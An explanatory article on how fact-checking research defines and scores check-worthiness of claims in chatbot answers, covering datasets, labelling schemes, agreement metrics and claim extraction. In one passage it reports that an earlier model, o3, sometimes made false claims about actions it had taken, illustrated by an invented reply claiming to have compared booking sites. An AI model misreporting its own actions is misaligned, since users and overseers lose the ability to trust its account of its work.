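# Check-worthiness of factual claims made by chatbots

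## What it means for a chatbot's claim to be worth checking

In fact-checking research, a claim is check-worthy when someone ought to verify it against an outside source, such as an official statistic or a news report, before relying on it. Researchers first used the idea to help journalists pick out statements from political debates and social media posts, and they now apply it to chatbots. Chatbots built on large language models can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and a single answer may contain some sentences that need checking and others that don't.

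Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a planned trip to Ottawa and gets this reply:

> What a great idea for a trip! Ottawa is more charming than Toronto. I compared several booking sites before answering. Canada is a country. In July 2025, a hotel room in Ottawa cost $231 a night on average.

The example reply, including its hotel price, is made up. Not all five of its sentences need an outside source. "What a great idea for a trip!" is a courtesy with nothing to confirm, and the comparison with Toronto is an opinion.

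The sentence about booking sites is a harder case. It describes something the program did, and it could be false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier model, o3, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. Checking the sentence would require a log of the program's own searches, since no travel guide or encyclopedia would record them.

Almost nobody would bother to check a chatbot's claim that "Canada is a country", though anyone could do so in seconds. A claim about a hotel price is more worth checking, because a traveller might set a budget by it and nobody can tell from reading the sentence whether the figure is right.

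### Four separate questions

Assessing a sentence from a chatbot involves four questions, and it helps to ask them one at a time. Is the sentence a factual claim, meaning that it presents something as true of the world, whether or not it is? Is it verifiable, meaning specific enough that evidence could in principle settle it? Is it check-worthy, meaning that it needs verification through external sources? Is it true?

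| Sentence | Factual claim? | Verifiable? | Check-worthy? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a great idea for a trip! | No | – | – | – |
| Ottawa is more charming than Toronto. | No | – | – | – |
| I compared several booking sites before answering. | Yes | Yes, from the program's log | No, public sources can't help | Unknown without the log |
| Canada is a country. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| In July 2025, a hotel room in Ottawa cost $231 a night on average. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown until someone checks |

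Opinions and factual claims can share a topic. *AVeriTeC* (2023) is a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Its written rules for human labellers classify "Cannabis should be legalized" as an opinion and "legalization of cannabis has helped reduce opioid deaths" as a factual claim. Whether a statement counts as a factual claim can also depend on where it appears. When OpenAI instructs a model to list the factual claims in an answer, it tells the model to leave out anything imaginative, such as a statement in a story or poem. Under that rule, the Ottawa hotel price would not count as a factual claim if a character in a short story said it.

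Verifiability depends mostly on how specific the sentence is. The hotel claim names a place, a month and an amount, so a searcher knows what to look for. "Ottawa hotels have become unreasonable" gives the searcher very little. The *AVeriTeC* guidelines include a similarly vague claim, that Amazon is hurting American towns, cities and states. Annotators were to record a more specific version, such as a loss of state tax revenue, if that was what the original fact-checkers had investigated.

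Check-worthiness is the least settled of the four, and researchers define it in competing ways, though the hotel price is an easy case.

Whether a claim is worth checking does not depend on whether it turns out to be true. Most claims that chatbots make are correct. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering four models, puts the share of incorrect claims between 4.5% and 12.9%. A check will therefore usually confirm what the chatbot wrote, but it can still be worth making because the reader could not have known the result beforehand. A false claim, meanwhile, may not need checking against an outside source. If a chatbot wrote that "Ottawa" has seven letters, the reader could count them.

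A claim can be worth checking even if the check doesn't settle it. One claim in *AVeriTeC* was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no record of an earlier one, but an earlier curfew might not have been recorded online, so the claim is labelled "not enough evidence" under the guidelines.

### Why not check everything

A professional fact-checker can spend several hours or days on one claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). Software is much faster, but long answers contain many claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how much work this takes for VeriScore, a program that scores the accuracy of long answers. An average answer of 14 sentences yielded 23 claims. VeriScore called a language model 14 times to extract the claims, ran 23 Google searches,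 and called a model another 23 times to compare each claim with the results. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds.

Other methods cost more. SAFE, another program of this kind, runs up to five searches for each claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that SAFE took about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer when it checked claims one at a time. The instructions in OpenAI's system card allow up to 100 claims per answer and three searches per claim, so a single answer could trigger 300 searches.

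These figures come from tests that ask for long, fact-filled answers. Everyday answers are shorter, averaging about six to eight correct claims each in OpenAI's chart, depending on the model. Checking all of those claims is feasible for one answer but much harder for a service that would have to check every answer it gives.

Checking nothing is risky too, because even with a low error rate, an answer is more likely to contain an error the more claims it makes. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, sorted the answers of one model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims and counted the claims that were unconfirmed, meaning hallucinated or unverified. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stayed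 close to 4% in every group.

If each of 20 claims has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real errors are less evenly spread. In every system that *AgenticFinBench* tested, the worst-affected tenth of the questions accounted for at least 38% of the unconfirmed claims.

Length may also make a chatbot's individual claims somewhat less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 90.5% at around 500.

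More efficient checking reduces the need to select claims but doesn't remove it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to group related claims and reuse what it finds for one claim on the others. Their best version needed about three searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. Part of the saving comes from skipping the search for groups of claims about which the model is confident, so the system still selects claims, but by its own confidence rather than by whether a reader needs them checked.

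### The fact-checking pipeline

Automated fact-checking usually runs as a pipeline, a series of steps in which each works on the output of the one before. For a chatbot's answer the steps are:

1. Extract the claims. The program turns the answer into a list of separate factual claims.
2. Select the claims worth checking. From the Ottawa reply, it would keep the hotel price and drop "Canada is a country".
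3. Retrieve evidence. It searches for hotel statistics covering Ottawa in July 2025.
4. Give a verdict. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

The subject here is the first two steps.

Guo and colleagues describe three stages because they treat finding the claims that need verification as one task. In a debate transcript, a program can often classify each sentence as worth checking or not. Chatbot answers tend to need a separate step to extract claims, since one sentence can contain several. OpenAI's instructions give the example of a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama that breaks down into six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

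Many systems for checking chatbot answers have no separate step for deciding which claims are worth checking. *VERISCORE* (2024), the paper behind the VeriScore program, criticises SAFE and an older method, FActScore, for extracting everything in an answer, verifiable or not. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) credits it with avoiding the "fallacy of treating all atomic claims as verifiable". An atomic claim contains a single piece of information.

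Filtering for verifiability removes opinions and advice but keeps obvious claims. Rajendhran and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state that reliable external sources can confirm. One of their examples is that Westborough is a town in Worcester, Massachusetts. "Canada is a country" would also pass this test, so a system that checks only for verifiability will look it up.

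The early steps also affect any final accuracy figure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion, one model picked out the fact-checkable claims in each chatbot message, and a second model searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers left conversations without any fact-checkable claim out of the accuracy calculation. The average therefore depended on which claims the first model picked, and the second model would not have checked any false claim that the first one missed.

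### How researchers score the selection

Researchers test how well a program selects claims by comparing its choices with gold labels, the human judgements that serve as the standard. For example, in an invented set of 20 claims from chatbot answers, a human labeller marks 10 as check-worthy. The program flags 12, including 8 of the 10 the labeller marked.

| | Human: check-worthy | Human: not check-worthy |
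|---|---|---|
| Program: check-worthy | 8 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false positives, FP) |
| Program: not check-worthy | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 6 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that the human also marked:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 8 / 12 ≈ 0.67

Recall is the share of the human's check-worthy claims that the program found:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 8 / 10 = 0.80

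Low precision wastes searches, four in this case, while low recall lets claims reach the reader unchecked. Fact-checkers tend to tolerate some false positives but do not want to miss a claim. For this reason, the designers of one claim detector described in *Automated Fact-Checking* (Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga, 2021) prioritized recall.

(Papers on chatbot accuracy also use "factual precision" for something else, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. That number measures the answer. Precision in the sense above measures the program that selects claims.)

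F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 16 / 22 ≈ 0.73

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The labellers can be a human and a program, or two humans, in which case kappa gives an idea of how far to trust the gold labels themselves. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

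kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, the human and the program agree on 14 of the 20 claims, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. The human labels 50% of the claims "check-worthy" and the program labels 60%. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on "check-worthy" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the claims and on "not check-worthy" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

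### Why flagging everything can score well

Now imagine a program that calls every claim check-worthy. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Its precision equals the share of claims that really are check-worthy. Write s for that share, and the formula becomes:

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

On the 20 claims above, s is 0.5 and the program that flags everything scores 0.67, close to the 0.73 of the program that flags claims selectively. If 16 of the 20 claims were check-worthy, it would score 0.89. That mix is not unusual. In one set of chatbot claims from *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025), 64% were check-worthy, which would give a program that flags everything an F1 of 0.78.

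The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a program adds nothing to its score by correctly not flagging "Canada is a country". When few claims are of that sort, flagging them all lowers precision only slightly.

A more selective program can even get a lower F1 than one that flags everything. Suppose 16 of 20 claims are check-worthy, and the selective program finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 1 other. Its F1 is 24 / 29, or 0.83, compared with 0.89 for flagging everything. Its kappa is higher, at about 0.39. Flagging everything gets a kappa of exactly 0, because a labeller who always gives the same answer agrees with the human only as often as chance predicts.

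Another remedy is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Zheng and colleagues use it for verdicts because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones in their data. A program that labels every claim "check-worthy" scores 0 on the "not check-worthy" label, so its F1 of 0.89 on the first label becomes a macro-F1 of 0.44.

Kappa and macro-F1 are not enough to decide which program to use. The selective program avoids 7 of 20 searches but leaves 4 check-worthy claims unchecked. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those claims were about.

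## How fact-checking research defines check-worthiness

Much of the research on check-worthiness builds on ClaimBuster, a program that picks out claims in political debates for journalists to check. To train it, its developers needed sentences that people had already sorted, and they took them from televised debates between US presidential candidates. Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, used three labels:

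| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | The sentence makes no factual claim | "But I think it's time to talk about the future." |
| Unimportant factual | The general public would not care whether the claim is true | "Next Tuesday is Election Day." |
| Check-worthy factual | The general public would want to know whether the claim is true | "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive." |

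The developers also describe check-worthy claims as the kind journalists look for, but they use the public's interest in the truth to separate the last two labels.

The 2015 dataset had 1,571 sentences from three election years. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) presented 23,533 sentences from all 33 debates held between 1960 and 2016. Labellers reached a clear majority on 22,281 of these, rating about 66% non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy.

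Hassan, Arslan and colleagues paid 405 people to label sentences. About one in ten was a hidden test sentence whose label three experts had already agreed on. The final labels come from the 101 participants who best matched the experts, including 86 students, five professors and four journalists. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), the team explains that it avoided crowdsourcing websites because the task requires some knowledge of US politics and a small trial on one such site produced poor labels.

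Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, object that selecting participants for their agreement with three experts may have captured what interested those experts. The objection seems right, because the definition concerns what the general public wants to know, and the public had little say in the labels. The screening did keep careless labellers out, as intended.

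Labellers had the most trouble with the "unimportant" label. Two labels were enough to settle 64% of the non-factual sentences and 52% of the check-worthy ones, but only 35% of the unimportant ones. The best labellers' most common mistake on test sentences was to call an unimportant claim check-worthy. Some of the official answers are also debatable. For example, the training material classes "this is a nation of immigrants" as unimportant, on the grounds that the public would not be interested in checking it.

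ClaimBuster itself doesn't give a yes or no. For each sentence x it estimates the probability that the sentence belongs to the check-worthy class:

score(x) = P(check-worthy | x)

Sentences can then go into a ranked list, and a journalist with time for five claims takes the top five.

### Copying what fact-checkers choose

Another way to build a dataset is to record which sentences professional fact-checkers chose to write about, without defining check-worthiness. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) uses the choices of nine news and fact-checking organisations that covered the 2016 US debates. CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, used the choices of one organisation, FactCheck.org, when it began in 2018.

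Professional fact-checkers are far more selective than ClaimBuster's labellers. In the 2018 CheckThat! data, Allein and Moens count 282 check-worthy sentences out of 8,946, or about 3%, compared with 24% in ClaimBuster's data. This is probably because a fact-checker who calls a claim check-worthy then has to research it and write an article, whereas a student labeller only has to click once.

Using professional fact-checkers' choices as labels introduces errors. Fact-checkers usually comment on a repeated claim only once, so the organisers of CheckThat! had to find the other occurrences by hand (*Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*, 2018). Allein and Moens point out a more serious problem. When a statement looks doubtful, FactCheck.org first asks the speaker for evidence, and if the evidence is good it publishes nothing. The dataset then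 labels the claim as not check-worthy, even though a professional chose to check it. A program trained on these labels therefore learns to find claims that failed a check, rather than claims worth checking.

The professionals also disagree with one another. Of 880 sentences in the data from nine organisations, all nine had selected just one. Seven had selected 12. The organisations' published criteria, which Allein and Moens compare, help to explain this:

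- FactCheck.org looks for factual statements that it suspects are wrong, and shifts its attention between presidential and congressional candidates with the election cycle.
- PolitiFact considers whether a statement is significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread, and tries to balance its coverage of Democrats and Republicans.
- Snopes follows its readers' searches, questions and comments, and tries not to judge importance itself.
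- Full Fact, a British charity, covers topics of national interest for which reference sources exist and for which it has expertise.

Of the four, Snopes comes closest to ClaimBuster's definition, since it actually measures what its readers want to know.

### Asking only whether a claim can be checked

Full Fact took a different approach when it built its own software. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) left out importance because they regarded it as an editorial judgement that fact-checkers should make, and one that changes over time. Claims about the EU, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. They also left out topic, because people disagree about whether a claim about drugs concerns crime or health, and the choice can be political.

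What remained was whether a claim can be checked with publicly available evidence. Full Fact's earlier definition, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", had proved too vague for volunteers to apply consistently, so the team asked them to choose one of seven types instead. The researchers then converted the types into a yes or no:

| Type | Example | Counted as a claim? |
|---|---|---|
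| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 wait longer than 6 weeks to be seen by a doctor." | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | Yes |
| Current laws or rules | A limit on how many children one adult may look after | Yes |
| Prediction | A forecast that school funding will fall by 5% | Yes |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | No |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | No |
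| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | No |

Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, applied the scheme to 6,304 sentences from British political television.

An early version of the guidance had a category for trivial claims. The team dropped it because they could not expect volunteers to agree on what is trivial. For example, some might call the statement that the EU has 27 members trivial, while others would treat it as a legal claim (and a false one at the time, when there were 28).

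Importance still affects what counts as a claim, through the "other" type. Anyone can look up how a politician voted, but voting records fall under "other", which is grouped with the non-claims. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues grouped them this way because volunteers often confused "other" with "not a claim" and because Full Fact seldom writes about the kinds of claim in that type. The second reason is editorial. The grouping also conflicts directly with ClaimBuster, whose developers use "He voted against the first Gulf War" as a model example of a check-worthy claim.

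Leaving out importance did little harm at Full Fact, because the software only highlights claims in a transcript and a fact-checker decides which to pursue. In four live sessions, it highlighted every claim that the fact-checkers had marked themselves. Usually no editor makes that choice for a chatbot's answer, so software that checks such answers must either look up every checkable claim or apply some criterion of importance.

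### Harm, policymakers and professional fact-checkers

Later editions of CheckThat! moved from debates to social media and split the judgement into separate questions. The 2022 edition used tweets about Covid-19 in five languages. According to *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024), its questions were whether a tweet contains a verifiable claim, whether the claim is check-worthy, whether it is harmful to society, and whether it deserves policymakers' attention.

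Harmful tweets are not always the ones that public authorities need to see. Consider two hypothetical tweets, one reporting that a town's only testing centre has run out of kits and another accusing a named nurse of faking vaccinations. The health authority should see the first, though the tweet itself hurts nobody. The second could ruin the nurse's life without requiring any change of policy.

For check-worthiness itself, the labeller had to say whether a professional fact-checker should verify the claim. Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli, in *WorthIt* (2025), a dataset of Italian social media posts, translated these guidelines and used them again. Their labellers considered three things before answering:

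1. Could the claim be false?
2. Could it be of public interest or affect the community?
3. Could it harm society, a group, an individual or an organisation?

Claims that any user could easily verify do not count as check-worthy. The example in the guidelines is the statement that China has half as many inhabitants as Italy. It is wildly false, but a professional's time would be wasted on it. (Researchers differ on how to treat easy and well-known claims, which is a subject in itself.)

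The first consideration, whether the claim could be false, is the most doubtful of the three when the text comes from a chatbot, because it depends on how suspicious the labeller is before anyone checks the claim. Suspicion works tolerably well on rumours that are recognisable as rumours, but a made-up hotel price looks the same as a real one. Allein and Moens would remove this consideration. They define check-worthiness as independent of whether a particular person believes the claim, given what that person already knows, but they accept that it depends on time, place and context.

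Some researchers select claims by topic instead. *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models* (2023) describes a dataset of environmental claims whose creators drew on a European Commission definition. The definition covers suggestions in advertising or other commercial communication that a product or service is good for the environment or less damaging than its competitors. A labeller can apply it fairly easily without guessing what interests the public. But it doesn't cover claims on other subjects that a chatbot may discuss, such as tax law or heart medicine.

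### Two dimensions, four combinations

Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFaCTA* that much of the confusion comes from conflating verifiability with check-worthiness. They call the two "perpendicular dimensions", meaning that knowing where a sentence falls on one does not tell you where it falls on the other. A sentence can therefore have both properties, neither, or either one alone. Their examples cover the two cases in which a sentence has only one of the properties, and ClaimBuster's examples can cover the other two.

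| | Verifiable | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthy | "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive." | "Democrats and the Media need to stop using the #Coronavirus to politicize things" |
| Not check-worthy | Italy's prime minister has announced a national lockdown | "I'm simply not going to do that." |

The two Covid-19 examples are tweets whose positions on check-worthiness come from CheckThat! 2021. The lockdown tweet is an odd fit for its cell, because millions of people had a strong interest in knowing whether Italy was locking down, and Ni and colleagues say only that such tweets are "maybe" not check-worthy. "Next Tuesday is Election Day" would be a better example.

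Ni and colleagues argue on practical grounds that a labeller can judge verifiability mostly from the sentence itself, perhaps with a little surrounding text. Check-worthiness also depends on context such as who made the claim and whether it is controversial. A climate scientist might find it self-evident that human-caused climate change is an immediate threat, while someone who distrusts climate models would want it checked. A program trained on the controversies of 2020 may also fail to recognise those of 2025. For these reasons they, like Full Fact, build their dataset around verifiability alone.

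Verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on how specific a statement is. Ni and colleagues count "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because university rankings offer evidence about it, but they consider "MIT is a good university" less verifiable.

### Can a pure opinion be check-worthy?

The top-right cell of the table is the controversial one, because it is hard to see what a fact-checker would do with a statement that can't be shown to be true or false.

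Some apparent opinions contain a separable factual claim. *AFaCTA* gives the example "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID". Removing "I believe" leaves a medical claim that researchers can test, and that could hurt someone who acts on it. An opinion can also become checkable when a speaker attributes it to somebody else. Daffara and colleagues tell their labellers to treat all reported speech as verifiable. A post quoting Pope Francis as calling the treatment of migrants criminal therefore counts, because one can find out whether he said it. The same would apply if a chatbot wrote "most economists oppose rent control", since economists can be surveyed about their views even though the merits of rent control may be a matter of opinion.

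Ni and colleagues also class Donald Trump's liking for well-done steak with ketchup as unverifiable, because it is a personal preference, but check-worthy, because critics have used it politically. Calling it unverifiable seems too strict. A journalist cannot observe his taste directly, but can ask a waiter what he orders.

The tweet about Democrats and the media is harder to defend as check-worthy. It demands that people behave differently and accuses them of bad motives. It might deserve a reply or an argument, but a search for evidence would not settle it. A fact-checker could investigate whether particular news reports exaggerated the number of deaths, but the tweet doesn't make that narrower claim. The labellers who called it check-worthy were probably responding to how politically charged it was.

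If "check-worthy" means needing verification through external sources, a pure opinion cannot qualify, and the top-right cell is empty once the factual parts have been taken out. ClaimBuster's labels allow only factual claims to be check-worthy, and Daffara and colleagues ask about check-worthiness only after a post has passed as verifiable. The two properties are therefore not fully independent, and only half of the argument in *AFaCTA* holds up, namely that plenty of verifiable claims are not worth checking.

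### How far labellers agree

If check-worthiness is more subjective than verifiability, people should agree on it less. Several teams have measured agreement. For example, in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) had three linguists label speech from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, using ClaimBuster's three categories.

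| Material | What people judged | Metric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| British political TV | Type of claim (seven types) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 |
| British political TV | Claim or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 or 0.70 |
| US political speeches | Verifiable or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 |
| Covid-19 tweets | Verifiable or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |
| Italian social media | Verifiable or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 |
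| Italian social media | Check-worthiness (five-point scale) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 |
| Knesset speech | Worth checking, not worth checking or not factual | Cohen's kappa, mean over pairs | 0.58 |

Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa, but it starts from disagreement. With D_o for the observed disagreement and D_e for the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

It can handle any number of labellers, even when each has labelled only part of the data. On an ordered scale, it can also count the difference between "probably yes" and "definitely yes" as a smaller disagreement than that between "yes" and "no".

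These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the datasets because they depend heavily on the choice of categories. In the British data, the same volunteers' labels gave an alpha of 0.70 when only quantities counted as claims (with personal experience and predictions left out) and 0.53 when causes, laws and predictions counted too. The team chose the version with lower agreement because it would miss fewer claims.

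The studies also measured agreement differently. The two labellers of the US speeches worked independently, and Ni and colleagues calculated kappa before any discussion. The two Italian labellers met after each round to correct mistakes, leaving only the disagreements they considered genuine differences of interpretation. Goldin and colleagues had three linguists each label the same 100 sentences but calculated agreement only on the 65 in which all three had found the same claims, which excludes some difficult cases. Even among those 65, all three linguists gave the same check-worthiness label to only 57% of the sentences.

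In the Italian dataset, the same two people judged 2,160 posts for both verifiability and check-worthiness. Their agreement, measured with the same metric, was 0.83 on verifiability and 0.69 on check-worthiness. This is the fairest comparison, and it supports the view that check-worthiness is more subjective, though one question had two possible answers and the other had five.

In the Italian data, both labellers found about two-thirds of the posts verifiable. One rated 1,011 posts (46.8%) probably or definitely check-worthy and the other 784 (36.3%), with 739 posts on both lists. The stricter labeller therefore picked only 45 posts that the other had not, while the more generous one picked 272. They seem to have mostly agreed on which claims matter more but set different thresholds for check-worthiness. A fact-checking service could tolerate this kind of disagreement, because it can adjust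 the threshold to suit its budget. The disagreement among the nine fact-checking organisations is more worrying, because they often chose different claims altogether.

### Who judges, and when

Judgements of check-worthiness vary partly with the labellers' backgrounds. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues describe a 2018 master's thesis by Hanto and Tostrup, who asked volunteers for their age, gender and education before they labelled sentences. Volunteers with a background in natural science largely agreed with one another about what was check-worthy, while those from the humanities and medicine agreed less. Older volunteers also did better on a set of control claims, with people in their forties ahead of those in their thirties, who were ahead of those in their twenties. Only 264 of the 2,100 labelled sentences met the thesis's standard for quality, so this is weak evidence about any particular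 group, but it is still a reason for caution about a dataset like ClaimBuster's, in which students did most of the labelling.

Judging check-worthiness by the general public's views can also disadvantage minorities. Guo and colleagues warn that most people may consider misinformation less check-worthy when it harms a marginalised community than when it targets the majority. Claims made by members of marginalised groups, however, may attract extra scrutiny. Guo and colleagues cite research in which journalists trusted stories from male sources more and so saw less need to verify them. Software trained on such choices could reproduce them.

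Check-worthiness also changes with time. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a false claim about Covid-19 could do more damage in 2021 than one about the Spanish flu, and journalists may already have debunked the older rumour. ClaimBuster's data may show the same effect. Hassan and colleagues noticed in 2015 that recent candidates had more check-worthy sentences than earlier ones, and concluded that the candidates were making more such claims. Allein and Moens suspect that the labellers cared more about recent politics. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish them from the labels alone, because nobody in 2004 labelled the 2004 debates by the same method.

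Allein and Moens conclude that check-worthiness is too subjective for a program to judge objectively. Since checking every factual claim would take too much computing, they suggest other filters, such as detecting rumours or speculation, or selecting claims by topic. These would help little with chatbots. A rumour detector relies on signs that a story is spreading, but a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may never be repeated. Filtering by topic brings back the political choices that Full Fact wanted to avoid. Allein and Moens's criticism is better taken as a warning about gold labels, because a program that disagrees with the labels may be wrong or may be applying another reasonable standard.

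### Which criteria have lasted

The datasets published in 2025 mostly combine the older criteria. Goldin and colleagues give each claim in their 4,987 Knesset sentences both a ClaimBuster label and a Full Fact type. For example, they label "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel" as worth checking and as a quantity. They also record how precise each number is, assuming that more exact figures are more worth checking. Daffara and colleagues keep CheckThat!'s criteria of public interest, harm and suspected falsehood, but not its question about policymakers. In both datasets, only statements that make a factual claim can be labelled check-worthy.

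In this research, check-worthy claims often contain numbers. In the 2015 ClaimBuster data, 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a number, compared with 6% of non-factual ones. In Setty and Becker's *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (2025), 188 of the 300 check-worthy claims were numerical. Numbers make a claim specific, and listeners can rarely confirm them from memory, though containing a number is not a criterion in itself.

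The podcast dataset is unusual because its labellers, recruited online, also gave their reasons for wanting a claim checked. They labelled 1,960 utterances from seven episodes, with three people on each task, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels. The share of check-worthy utterances differed little by topic, at about 16% in news and politics and about 14% in health and wellness, but the labellers' reasons varied more.

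| Reason for checking | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would help me understand the topic better | 127 | 42% |
| It matters for the public | 77 | 26% |
| It could do harm if false | 54 | 18% |
| It is surprising or hard to believe | 24 | 8% |
| I want to know whether a prominent person really said it | 18 | 6% |

Public interest, the only test ClaimBuster uses, made up about a quarter of the reasons labellers gave for checking podcast claims. The most common reason was the listener's wish to learn. The sample is small, and labellers could choose their podcasts, which may have made curiosity a more common reason. Still, many labellers gave a personal reason for checking a claim when they had the option.

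### One reader instead of a public

The difference between public and personal reasons matters for chatbots because most of their answers have a single reader. A presidential debate has an audience of millions, so it makes sense to ask what they would want to know. Several of the usual criteria don't apply to a private chat, where the answer has not gone viral, no prominent politician is speaking, and no policymaker will see it.

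ClaimBuster's test of what the general public would think of a claim works for statements about vaccines or unemployment, but it fails for many of the things people ask chatbots about. A visitor with one free day cares whether a small museum in Ottawa opens on Mondays, but few other people do. ClaimBuster's labellers would have had good reason to call a claim about the museum's opening days unimportant, just as its developers did with "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."

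A chatbot may reach a kind of public if it gives thousands of people the same wrong opening hours, but someone labelling a single conversation cannot tell whether others got the same answer.

Labellers could instead ask whether the particular reader would want to know if the claim is true. The harm question in the Italian guidelines already allows for this, since harm to one individual is enough. But a labeller then has to work out who the reader is and what they intend to do. A pharmacy student may use a claim about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol to answer an exam question, while the parent of a sick child may follow the same claim as an instruction. The labeller could tell these readers apart only from the rest of the conversation, if at all.

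## How a chatbot's answer is divided into claims and sorted by kind

Checking a whole answer against a source in one step works badly when the answer makes several claims. In *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*, Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 6,980 questions and then judge whether a retrieved passage supported each answer. When the model wrongly approved an answer, the main reason was that the passage supported only part of it. For example, its answer about how Van Gogh painted mentioned thick paint, strong colours, working outdoors and drawing on his emotions, but the passage confirmed only the thick paint.

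In a second experiment, Huo and colleagues had the model list the statements in each answer and check them one by one. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore also work from a list of claims, so their results depend on how good the list is.

### From a reply to a list of claims

The Ottawa reply needs little splitting, because none of its five sentences makes more than one claim. Suppose it had a sixth, also made up: "It fell to $164 in November, which is a lovely time to visit." Getting from the reply to a list of candidate claims then takes four steps:

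1. Split the text into sentences. There are six.
2. Break each sentence into single claims. The new sentence makes two: "It fell to $164 in November" and "November is a lovely time to visit."
3. Decontextualise each claim, which means rewriting it so that a reader can understand it without the text around it. The first of the two becomes "The average price of a hotel room in Ottawa fell to $164 a night in November 2025."
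4. Discard what cannot be verified. The courtesy, the comparison with Toronto and the remark about November being lovely all go. So does the sentence about booking sites, if the program can consult only public sources.

Three claims remain: the two hotel prices and "Canada is a country".

Ordinary software can split an answer into sentences, but it may treat a whole bulleted list as one sentence if the items lack full stops, and chatbot answers often contain such lists. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) avoids this by dividing the text at line breaks first. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) extracts claims from one sentence at a time because the model did much better that way. When given a whole answer, it tended to leave information out or make some up.

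### How far to split

A program can keep splitting a sentence into smaller claims almost indefinitely. Metropolitansky and Larson start with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which makes a claim about each state, and show that further splitting could eventually produce "California exists". Similarly, Huo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract three statements from the answer "Andra Day sings the song 'Rise Up'", including that the song exists and that there is a singer named Andra Day.

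Splitting an answer into too many claims wastes searches and can distort an accuracy score. In *VERISCORE*, human reviewers found that SAFE had split a description of Longwood House into separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would count three times.

Wang and colleagues told their annotators not to split claims too finely. For instance, the date of the US Capitol riot should stay in one claim, not be divided into one for the day and another for the year. The annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those.

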